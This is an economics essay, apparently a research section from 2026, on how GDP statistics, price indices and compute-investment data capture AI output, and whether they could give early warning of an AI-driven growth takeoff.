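Santiago Calderón's BEA working paper, *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets* (2026), estimates the value of the data that American organizations create for their own use. He multiplies pay in each occupation by the share of work that goes into creating data, adjusted for overlap with other assets (40 percent for data scientists, for example, and 90 percent for data entry keyers), then scales up the result to include other costs. This investment grew from $205 billion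 in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, or about 3 percent of GDP. Yet counting it would have raised average annual growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points.

Something similar happened when BEA began to count research as investment in 2013. According to SemiAnalysis, the change added about $3.6 trillion in total to American output over the 1990s but raised growth only slightly. A newly recognized asset raises growth noticeably only if investment in it is large and growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Spending on AI models may meet that condition, so the effect could be larger than it was for data.

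Classifying a model as an asset does not solve the laboratory's problem, because BEA would still value the model at cost. Santiago Calderón's price index for data allows for productivity, but it uses a five-year average of productivity growth in two computer industries. If productivity in both industries doubled in one year, after a period of no change, the adjustment would lower the price by 13 percent in that year. The rest of the adjustment would be spread over the next four years, which is much too slow for a warning.

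BEA values films, books and music differently, by estimating the future income from new works, net of selling costs, and discounting it at 7 percent a year. Under a similar rule, a model that cost $1 billion to train and then earned $1.5 billion a year for two years would count as about $2.7 billion of investment, well above its cost. But BEA's method starts with actual revenue, and a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would have no revenue from it.

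Coyle and Poquiz note that AI can produce assets such as software, designs and music at almost no cost to the user, so valuing them at cost would give a figure near zero. Market prices are also hard to use, because it is unclear what counts as one unit of a song, or whether an AI-generated song should have the same value as one by a famous artist.

### Free services

GDP measures household consumption mostly by what households spend. Prices let statisticians add up very different products without judging how much people enjoy them, and a free chatbot has no price.

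Suppose an AI company takes $50 in subscriptions and buys $10 of electricity to serve its paying users. The company's value added is $40, the power company's is $10 (if it buys nothing from other firms), and GDP is $50. The AI company then opens a free version that attracts just as many users and needs another $10 of electricity. Its value added falls to $30, the power company's rises to $20, and GDP is still $50, even though the number of users has doubled.

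Many people use AI services for free. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025 showing about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service, compared with an estimated 400 million weekly users. They add that businesses also use free services, which makes it harder to trace how the technology industry contributes to other industries.

### What users would accept to give up AI

One way to value free services is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without them. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) developed this method for digital goods in general. The method now supports GDP-B (B for "benefits"), a proposed supplement to GDP that includes consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

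Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, all users of generative AI. They offered each person one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month starting the next morning. They then estimated a demand curve from the share who refused each amount, and took the area under it up to $500 as the average value per user.

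The average value per user rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the later figure by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. By one estimate, worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was $14.2 billion in 2025. The newest survey, which Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

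A minority of users accounts for much of the surplus. The median value in March 2026 was about $11, and using it instead of the $124.50 average would reduce the surplus from $172 billion to about $16 billion. About 12 percent of respondents refused to give up the tools for $500. The calculation values each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the average. In an earlier set of responses, presented by Collis, 44 percent of users would have given up the tools for $1, while 12 percent would have refused $400.

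The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when no money changes hands. The samples also came from online panels, whose members may be keener on technology than other AI users. The $500 cap, however, lowers the average, and respondents may not have thought of AI built into search engines and other products, which would lower it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias probably affects every survey similarly, so the change over time is more reliable than the level.

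### Production or welfare

Many national accountants would reply that none of this is missing from GDP, because GDP is designed to measure production, not welfare. Coyle and Poquiz accept this. If a chatbot sorts patients as accurately as a clinic did and recorded output falls, they see a known limitation of GDP as a welfare measure, not a productivity paradox. GDP also leaves out volunteering and unpaid childcare, as Nguyen notes, and it can rise after a natural disaster because of spending on repairs.

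The reply is convincing for consumer surplus. People get surplus from coffee, tap water and almost everything else they buy, so it would be inconsistent to add the surplus from AI to a total that excludes the rest.

It is less convincing for the free answers themselves, which take chips, electricity and staff to produce. SemiAnalysis cites a test the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, under which work is productive if a household could pay someone else to do it. Preparing a tax return or planning a trip with a chatbot would pass, but so would unpaid cooking and cleaning at home, which statisticians have always left out of GDP. Britain's Office for National Statistics valued such household production at 63.1 percent of GDP, according to figures SemiAnalysis cites. Statisticians could include free AI by recording what it costs to provide as household consumption, one of several options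 that Coyle and Poquiz list. That would count the service as production without requiring a survey of how much people like it.

Including the entire consumer surplus would not help a warning system much either. It grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2 percent of GDP. The surveys measure how many people use chatbots and how much they would miss them, so a laboratory could speed up its research many times over before either number changed.

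## How price indices hide or exaggerate AI growth

Even when AI output has a price and goes to a final customer, its effect on real GDP depends on the deflator:

1 + real growth = (1 + growth in spending) / (1 + change in price)

Suppose spending on a product rises 142 percent in a year. If its price stays constant, real output also rises 142 percent, but if the price for the same quality falls 94 percent, real output rises about fortyfold. Estimates of AI's real growth therefore differ mainly because researchers disagree about its price.

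### Why AI is hard to price

A price index has to compare the same product at two dates. When products change, statisticians have two main methods. A matched-model index follows products that are on sale at both dates. A hedonic index estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as a computer's speed or memory, and uses the estimates to work out how much of a price change reflects a change in quality.

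*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), argues that hedonic methods suit AI badly. These methods need a stable list of characteristics, and AI often improves in jumps. Matched-model indices can miss improvements in a product's quality. For example, Microsoft sells its office software with and without the AI assistant Copilot, so statisticians could track the price difference between the two versions. But Copilot could do much more in 2026 than at its launch in late 2023, and an index that followed only the price difference would not count that improvement.

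Agencies can also be slow to add new products to an index. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent, so the index never recorded that fall (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016, *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*).

Official software prices have recently risen while a given level of AI ability has become much cheaper. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found that this category of consumer spending made an unprecedented contribution to the rise in US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, between November 2025 and March 2026. The contribution was more than nine standard deviations above its average since 2000. As the measured price rose, each dollar spent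 in this category counted as less real output.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate

Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI computing from electricity use instead of relying on official prices. For a given mix of AI chips, the amount of computing rises in proportion to the power the chips use. They combine projections of data-center electricity use with each chip type's power rating and share of the installed stock to estimate how many hours each type ran. They then multiply those hours by hourly rental prices to get total spending. This is an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent, so it includes computing that companies used themselves or gave away to free users. They also measure computing in physical terms by converting every chip into H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick.

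| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Computing, in H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Real growth of inference | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Real growth of training | | 782% | 788% |
| Real growth of all AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Spending grew about 144 percent a year. Computing grew about 213 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

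Korinek and McKelvey measure the price of inference using data from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. For each level of benchmark performance, they track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The price per token fell about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens from a model of the same standard. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers, and the price of an answer fell about 94 percent. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold, and multiplying that by 16 gives almost 39-fold growth in inference after adjusting for price.

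The calculation for training relies on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two thirds each year. A unit of computing therefore achieves about as much as three units did a year earlier. Combined with the threefold rise in the amount of computing, this makes real training output grow almost ninefold.

The overall figure for 2025 is the simple average of 3,754 percent for inference and 788 percent for training, because Korinek and McKelvey assume, on only anecdotal evidence, that companies divide their computing equally between the two. The assumption changes the result, but not its order of magnitude. If inference took a quarter of the computing, AI output would have grown about 1,530 percent in 2025, and if it took three quarters, about 3,010 percent.

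The use of benchmarks matters more, because the price index treats two models with the same score as interchangeable, but buyers evidently don't. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score. Yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. An index that follows the cheapest model at each score probably exaggerates how fast prices fell for the models people chose. The average price developers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because they kept moving to better models as the old ones became cheaper.

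The index could also err in the other direction. It adds a new top level of performance only in the month after a model first reaches it, so it leaves out the value of doing what no earlier model could.

For their spending and price figures, Korinek and McKelvey also assume that the rental price of each type of chip stayed constant and that AI companies' profit margins on inference stayed roughly the same. As a check, they made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales, which shows spending growing even faster, by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025.

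### Other measures of AI prices

Other researchers find much smaller price declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, equivalent to annual declines of 47 and 36 percent.

Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The trend price fell 24.5 percent a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the annual decline was 38.5 percent, though with so few models the plausible range is 14 to 56 percent. They left out the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because they regarded its price as a one-time shock from a new competitor. R1 launched at $1.37 per million tokens, compared with $45 for GPT-4, the first model in their series. An index that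 tracked the cheapest model at each capability level would fully count such a launch.

| Price measure | Annual fall | Real growth if spending rises 142% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at each benchmark level, adjusted for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | about 3,750% |
| Economy models (Du) | 47% | 355% |
| Leading models at launch, divided by capability score (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 294% |
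| Mid-tier models (Du) | 36% | 279% |
| Leading models at launch, unadjusted (Bontadini and colleagues) | 24.5% | 221% |
| Average price paid per token (Demirer and colleagues) | about 0% | 142% |

Much of the gap comes from how each measure converts a test score into quality. Dividing by the Epoch score makes GPT-5, at 150, count as only 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 130, although it can do many tasks the older model could not. Following the cheapest model at a fixed score avoids this problem but assumes that the score captures everything buyers care about. Demirer and colleagues warn that an extra point may be worth more at one end of a scale than at the other. Without a measure of what a higher score is worth to users, the evidence can't show whether real AI output grows fourfold or fortyfold in a year.

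### From AI output to GDP growth

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's quality improvements would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. These are upper bounds because they assume that every improvement passes directly into goods and services for final customers. In practice, businesses buy most AI services as intermediate inputs, and nobody knows how much the improvements raise the value of what those businesses sell.

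Even on this generous assumption, the result depends on the formula that combines AI with the rest of the economy. BEA's Fisher index combines two simpler ones: the Laspeyres, which uses the earlier year's prices, and the Paasche, which uses the later year's. In the formulas below, p stands for prices and q for quantities, 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later, and Σ means a sum over all products:

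Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP", which treats AI as a separate economy that trades with the human one. It rose from $102.5 billion in 2024 to $250.7 billion in 2025, and in real terms it grew 2,658 percent, to 27.6 times its 2024 level. Suppose the rest of the US economy produced $29,200 billion in both years, at unchanged prices.

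| Billions of dollars | At 2024 prices | At 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| AI output in 2024 | 102.5 | 9.1 |
| AI output in 2025 | 2,827 | 250.7 |
| Rest of the economy, each year | 29,200 | 29,200 |
| Growth of the total | 9.3% (Laspeyres) | 0.8% (Paasche) |

The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of growth measured at 2024 prices and at 2025 prices, gives 5.0 percent. At 2024 prices, the AI output of 2025 would be worth $2.8 trillion, almost a tenth of the economy, though customers would never have bought so much at those prices. At 2025 prices, the AI output of 2024 would be worth only $9 billion, so a 27-fold increase adds little to the total.

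If the calculation uses spending on AI computing and the 2,271 percent growth rate in place of AI GDP, the result is 7.0 percent with a Laspeyres index, 0.7 percent with a Paasche index and 3.8 percent with a Fisher index. The Fisher result for 2024 is about 1.7 percent. Rounded, the two Fisher results match the upper bound of 2 and 4 points. The 2,271 percent rate is itself a Laspeyres result, because it weights inference and training by their shares of spending before the growth. A Fisher index would give about 1,750 percent.

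Measured growth also depends on how often statisticians update the weights. If the rise in AI GDP came in four equal quarterly steps, and statisticians calculated a Fisher index for each quarter and multiplied the results together, growth over the year would be 2.0 percent instead of 5.0 percent. This is because each step would use prices close to those buyers were paying at the time.

The formulas disagree this much only because the assumed fall in price is so large. With the 38.5 percent decline that Bontadini and colleagues estimate, the Laspeyres result is 1.0 percent, the Paasche 0.6 and the Fisher 0.8. The operators of a warning system that used quality-adjusted AI output would therefore need to commit to a price index and formula in advance. Otherwise, they could get almost any result from barely visible growth to the fastest in decades from the same spending.

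### Does GDP ignore whatever technology transforms?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has transformed least. In his example, an economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units. Total output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises only 36 percent at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50, because the 12 extra units of brass add just $1.20.

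Wentworth concluded that the smooth historical growth of GDP is almost no evidence of whether an AI takeoff would be smooth. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would calculate growth using the prices that followed the jump. Whatever AI had not made cheaper, such as Old Master paintings, would dominate the total, so GDP growth would still look smooth.

This argument applies to an index that uses a single recent year's prices for all of history. BEA stopped doing that in 1996. It now calculates a Fisher index for each pair of adjacent years and links, or chains, the results. A commenter on Wentworth's post quoted BEA's explanation that it would "in effect, use every year as a base year." Statistical agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia also chain their figures. For the apples and brass, the Fisher index gives growth of 102 percent, so the effect of the new technique would have been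 obvious in that year's chained GDP.

Wentworth acknowledged the change of method but thought his conclusion held over long periods, and an extension of his example partly supports him. Suppose the price of brass falls tenfold and production rises fivefold every year. Chained GDP grows 102 percent in the first year, then 67, 41 and 23 percent. Growth slows because brass falls from half of all spending to a ninth by the start of the fourth year, which reduces its weight in the index.

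AI will follow this path only if its price falls faster than its use grows. So far use has grown faster. Spending on AI computing has risen about 2.4-fold a year, so AI's weight in GDP has been growing. Cheaper tokens alone would probably not have produced that growth. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price cut raises use of a model by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run, which leaves spending almost unchanged. Better models and new uses presumably account for most of the increase. If these came more slowly while prices kept falling, AI's weight could start to shrink, as brass's does.

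### Earlier claims that GDP was missing growth

Economists had a similar debate about the internet. US productivity growth slowed sharply after 2004, just as smartphones, search engines and social networks spread, and some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the gains.

If output per hour had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace of 3¼ percent a year, the US business sector would have produced $3 trillion more in 2015. Byrne and colleagues tested whether measurement errors explained this shortfall. They replaced the official price indices for computers and communications equipment with better ones, adjusted the prices of software and specialized equipment, counted more kinds of intangible investment, and made rough allowances for internet access and online shopping. These corrections raised estimated growth after 2004 by less than they raised it for earlier years, so the slowdown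 became slightly larger. Official prices for some equipment had become less accurate, but the United States was producing much less of it, so the errors had a smaller effect on GDP.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, asked whether the missing output was plausible at all. He put it at $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American, and ran four tests:

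- The slowdown also occurred in at least two dozen other advanced economies, and it was no larger in countries where digital technology made up more of the economy.
- The largest estimate of consumer surplus from the internet came to about a third of the missing output, and most were less than a tenth.
- To account for all of it, productivity in the digital industries would have had to rise 363 percent in 11 years.
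- Gross domestic income had exceeded GDP, as it might if firms paid workers to make products that they then gave away. But the gap had opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from profits, not wages.

Both studies examined whether measurement had become worse, because a constant error cannot explain a slowdown. A constant error cannot hide a takeoff either. If official figures always understate growth by half a percentage point, a rise from 2 to 6 percent will appear as a rise from 1.5 to 5.5 percent. Only a growing error can hide an acceleration, and the error that AI prices introduce into GDP could grow quickly because AI is becoming a larger part of the economy. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI GDP rose from about 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, so the same percentage error in AI prices would distort GDP more than twice as much in 2025.

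### When AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey accept the findings about the internet but expect AI to differ once it replaces workers instead of assisting them. Today, customers compare a model with other models, so each cheaper model forces down the price of the rest. Once AI can do a worker's whole job, customers may compare its price with a wage. Prices could then stop falling or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would show up in GDP much more directly.

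As a rough calculation, suppose AI prices stop falling and AI output roughly triples each year, in line with recent growth in computing. The $250 billion AI economy of 2025 would reach about $790 billion after one year and $2.5 trillion after two. If all of that growth were extra final output, it would add nearly 2 percent to GDP in the first year and more than 5 percent in the second. The choice of index formula would no longer matter, because the three indices agree when prices don't change. The gain would be smaller if displaced workers stayed unemployed, since GDP would lose the output they used to produce.

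Critics of this kind of quality adjustment reply that falling prices may reflect falling value. People use the first units of a scarce product for the most important tasks, then find less important uses as it becomes cheap. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that transistors in 1960 ran banking systems and plotted the paths of moon missions, while many now play short videos. Another gave the example of wine made in 2058. Nobody can buy it today at any price, and it will be cheap in 2058, but nobody would call that change a revolution because other wine is nearly as good. On this view, real GDP correctly gives cheap goods little weight, since a price shows what one more unit is worth to its buyer.

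Wentworth answered that current prices undervalue the earlier units, because some buyers would have paid far more for them. That is true, but GDP leaves out this difference, called consumer surplus, for every product. The critics' position is stronger as a description of what AI adds to people's lives in a given year. Korinek and McKelvey themselves note that people use powerful models for tasks that are simple or bring only marginal benefits. Many customers also seem to have little use for the highest-scoring models. In OpenRouter's data, 90 percent of tokens at the end of 2025 came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index where the best scored above 0.7.

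The low marginal value of computing capacity today is a poor guide to what the same capacity could do after a further advance. Chips that now answer trivial questions could run automated researchers as soon as the software was good enough, and nobody could predict this from the price of those answers. Afterwards, if the price of a fixed level of AI ability stopped falling while use kept growing fast, that might be a sign that customers had begun to pay for AI as a replacement for workers. A shortage of chips could produce the same pattern, so anyone watching for this signal would also have to track the supply of computing power.

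## Compute investment as a warning signal

AI can't do a large share of an economy's work until the data centers to run it exist, so spending on computing capacity should rise well before output does. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) is a Federal Reserve note on public data for tracking AI. It says that a technology with such wide uses usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change afterward, sometimes years later.

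Christiano's argument that spending to automate AI research would give early notice depended on this gap. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) calculates that the United States already invests about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, in data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that capacity is used for AI research.

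### The available series

| Series | What it covers | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers and peripheral equipment (BEA) | Servers, but also ordinary office computers | Quarterly, about four weeks after the quarter ends |
| Data-center construction (Census Bureau) | Buildings, without the computers inside | Monthly, about a month later |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies | Land, buildings, servers and networking equipment worldwide | Quarterly, within about six weeks |
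| Production of semiconductors and other components (Federal Reserve) | Output of factories in the United States | Monthly, about two weeks later |
| Trade in computers and chips (Census Bureau) | Equipment that crosses the US border | Monthly; totals within four weeks, details later |

BEA's series is the most direct measure of the boom. Real investment in computers was 65.4 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Real gross private domestic investment* (2026). Data-center construction should move even sooner, because a company needs a building before it can install servers. But buildings make up the smaller part of a data center's value. Soto and colleagues judged in July 2026 that construction, equipment investment and company spending were all still growing rapidly.

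Company accounts show a similar pattern. Eight large technology firms spent $245 billion on capital investment in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). US imports of servers nearly doubled over those nine months compared with a year earlier, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. By the third quarter of 2026, semiconductors, computers, their components and telecommunications equipment made up 28 percent of all US imports, according to analysts at the company Euler cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

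American chip production is a weaker guide, because Asian manufacturers make most AI chips. Soto and colleagues use it mainly to judge whether supply is catching up with demand. They also follow South Korean export prices, because the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip. A continued rise in companies' capital expenditure while construction leveled off might be an early sign of shortages, or of a shift from building capacity to buying software and services.

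Shortages raise prices, which makes every series in current dollars harder to interpret. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades until the AI boom. Part of the growth in spending therefore bought no extra computing. Christiano counted such price rises as an early sign of takeoff, but a speculative boom would cause them too.

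### Separating AI from ordinary computing

None of these series covers AI alone. A common solution is to extend the trend from before 2023, when the boom began, and treat any spending above it as AI investment. Soto and colleagues cite a 2025 Federal Reserve paper by Brandsaas and colleagues as an example of this method. Furman similarly uses the trend from 2015 to 2022. By his figures, spending in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded the trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, so about half of the 2.5 percent total counts as part of the AI boom.

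The estimate becomes less accurate with time, because nobody can observe what firms would have bought without AI. Suppose firms spent $100 billion on computers in 2022 and $300 billion in 2026. If spending without AI had grown 3 percent a year, it would have reached $113 billion by 2026, leaving $187 billion for AI. At 8 percent a year, it would have reached $136 billion, leaving $164 billion. The two estimates of AI investment differ by $23 billion in 2026 and would differ by $58 billion by 2030.

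The boom may be changing ordinary investment. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. If AI companies have also bid up chip prices enough that other firms put off buying computers, the old trend overstates ordinary spending and the method understates AI's share. But if firms now run their ordinary software on servers bought for AI, the method overstates AI's share.

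For a warning system, detecting a sudden change matters more than measuring the exact level. The baseline is good enough to do this, because the growth of ordinary spending is uncertain by perhaps a few percentage points a year, while total investment in computers has recently grown by more than 60 percent a year.

### An imported server

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that. Suppose a cloud company imports the rack for $3 million and pays American firms $1.5 million for the rest.

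| | Servers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$3.0 million | +$1.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| Imports (subtracted) | −$3.0 million | $0 | −$3.0 million |
| GDP | $0 | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million |

Investment rises by $4.5 million, but GDP rises by only $1.5 million, all of it from construction and installation. If the rack arrives in one quarter and the company installs it in the next, the rack still adds nothing to GDP in either quarter. BEA first records it as an addition to inventories, then as a withdrawal from inventories and an equal amount of investment.

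The larger effect on GDP comes once the rack is running. Cloud companies rent out a rack of this kind for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. That income adds to GDP directly only if the customers are households, foreign firms, or laboratories that record the cost as research.

### The third quarter of 2026

The same offset appeared across the whole economy in the third quarter of 2026. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in BEA's first estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives the same number for "computers and related equipment", but the BEA category also includes communications equipment and medical instruments.

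Business investment in equipment added 1.16 percentage points to third-quarter GDP growth, the most in six years, while imports subtracted 2.64 points, according to Gulf Times' *Robust consumer spending, AI-related investment power US economy in third quarter* (2026). Both totals include plenty that has nothing to do with AI. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares only investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that their contributions to growth roughly canceled out. This was still true after BEA raised its growth estimate to 4.3 percent, a revision that IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) attributes partly to new price data for software.

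Software investment was growing, so imports of computers and chips must have subtracted more from growth than investment in computers added. Some of the imported equipment probably went into inventories, which added 1.61 percentage points to growth in the first estimate. The Euler analysts estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points in total.

BEA's tables for earlier quarters show how much the offset can vary. The first column below shows how much investment in computers contributed to GDP growth. The second shows the contribution of all final sales of computers, which adds purchases by consumers, government and foreigners and subtracts imports.

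| Percentage points, at an annual rate | Investment in computers | Final sales of computers, net of imports |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | +0.38 | +0.28 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about +0.6 | −0.31 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about +0.6 | −0.09 |

The 2025 investment figures come from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), and the final sales figures come from FRED's series for final sales of computers. The two figures of 0.6 are approximations. FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2026) shows that computers added 3.24 and then 3.32 points to the growth of private fixed investment, which is about 18 percent of GDP. In both quarters, real investment in computers was at least 65 percent higher than a year earlier, but final sales of computers lowered GDP growth.

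Investment and imports also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that BEA based its first estimate of third-quarter investment in information processing equipment mainly on import data. A warning system that treated a jump in both series as two separate signals would count the same shipments twice.

### How much AI investment adds to growth

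Soto and colleagues estimate the net contribution to GDP growth by adding the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracting that of net computer imports. Each item's contribution, at an annual rate, is roughly four times its share of GDP times its real growth over the quarter. If computer investment is 1.2 percent of GDP and grows 10 percent in a quarter, it contributes 4 × 0.012 × 10, or 0.48 percentage points. If computer imports are 1 percent of GDP and grow just as fast, they subtract 0.40 points, leaving 0.08.

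Some imported computers go to consumers, so Soto and colleagues scale down the import share by multiplying it by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. If capital goods make up 60 percent of those imports, the amount subtracted for imports falls to 0.24 points and the net contribution triples to 0.24 points. The adjustment treats laptops and servers alike, so it probably subtracts too little when a surge in imports consists mostly of servers.

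Other estimates of the effect are also modest. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, it averaged about a fifth of GDP growth.

Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which accounts for reactions such as higher interest rates. He assumes that three quarters of the extra equipment and construction comes from abroad. In his simulation, the buildout had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. If the buildout kept growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the gain would be only about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028.

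These estimates measure what the boom adds to American output now. A warning system should measure how fast capacity is growing, using gross investment. That figure includes imports, which matter here because an imported server can run as many automated researchers as an American-made one.

### Blind spots

Leasing hides capacity from anyone who follows company accounts. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI laboratories build some of their capacity and buy or lease the rest. The large cloud companies also increasingly lease data centers. If a laboratory leases a $10 billion data center from a property developer, the investment may not appear in the capital expenditure of any technology company that analysts track. BEA and the Census Bureau would still record it, because they count buildings and equipment no matter who buys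 them.

Official US investment figures leave out data centers that companies build abroad, and by most estimates about half of the world's data-center capacity is outside the United States. Company accounts include foreign sites, so comparing them with the official figures could in principle show how much capacity is going abroad, but leasing distorts the comparison.

Company figures also include much that is unrelated to AI. Amazon is consistently the biggest spender, but it also owns warehouses and delivery networks, so servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on its books at the end of 2025.

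If firms design their own chips, a growing stock of compute could look like falling investment. Suppose a chip company charges $30,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make. A cloud company that designs an equally good chip and pays a manufacturer $10,000 each gets the same computing power but records only a third as much equipment spending. Its design work counts as research, and nobody can tell it apart from other research projects. Google already designs some of its own AI chips with help from the chip company Broadcom.

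BEA treats semiconductors as components, which causes another error. If a cloud company imports $10 million of loose chips for its own data center, BEA subtracts the import but adds no investment, so measured GDP falls by $10 million. Carpinelli and colleagues raise the possibility that statisticians also misclassify some complete AI servers as components.

The most serious limitation of these statistics is that they don't show how companies use their chips. According to Carollo and colleagues, the same data centers serve research, training and customers. Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 chips moves 30,000 of them from answering customers to running automated AI researchers. It buys nothing, so equipment investment, imports and construction don't change. More of its costs would count as research investment, but BEA's trend-based first estimate would miss the shift. The five series can therefore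 show how large an AI research effort could become, but not when it has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

### Bubbles and other false alarms

Companies invest because they expect a return, and they can be wrong. Furman cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the data-center buildout, already larger than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, will also exceed the railway boom. Railways and the internet changed the economy a great deal, but neither doubled output in four years. A warning rule based on investment alone would have given a false alarm both times.

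Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, uses a standard equation that shows why investment data can't settle the matter:

growth of the capital stock = ψ log q − δ

Here q is the market value of existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it, ψ measures how strongly investment responds to that value, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose ψ is 0.25 and the capital stock is steady. If rising share prices then raise q by half, the stock begins to grow by about 10 percent a year. This growth is the same whether investors have correctly foreseen a takeoff or become too optimistic.

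Rising share prices can also lift GDP before AI produces anything, because shareholders spend some of their gains. Furman estimates that the buildout and the rise in AI-related shares together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, twice the effect of the buildout alone. The growth from this spending is AI-driven in a sense, but it depends on what people believe about AI's future earnings.

Those beliefs weakened in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Official investment figures for those months will not appear until 2027, so the newest BEA data cover only the period before the drop. Goldman Sachs had written in late October that the boom's peak impulse was passing, according to Lichtenberg. The impulse can fade while spending stays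 very high, because spending adds to growth only while it is rising.

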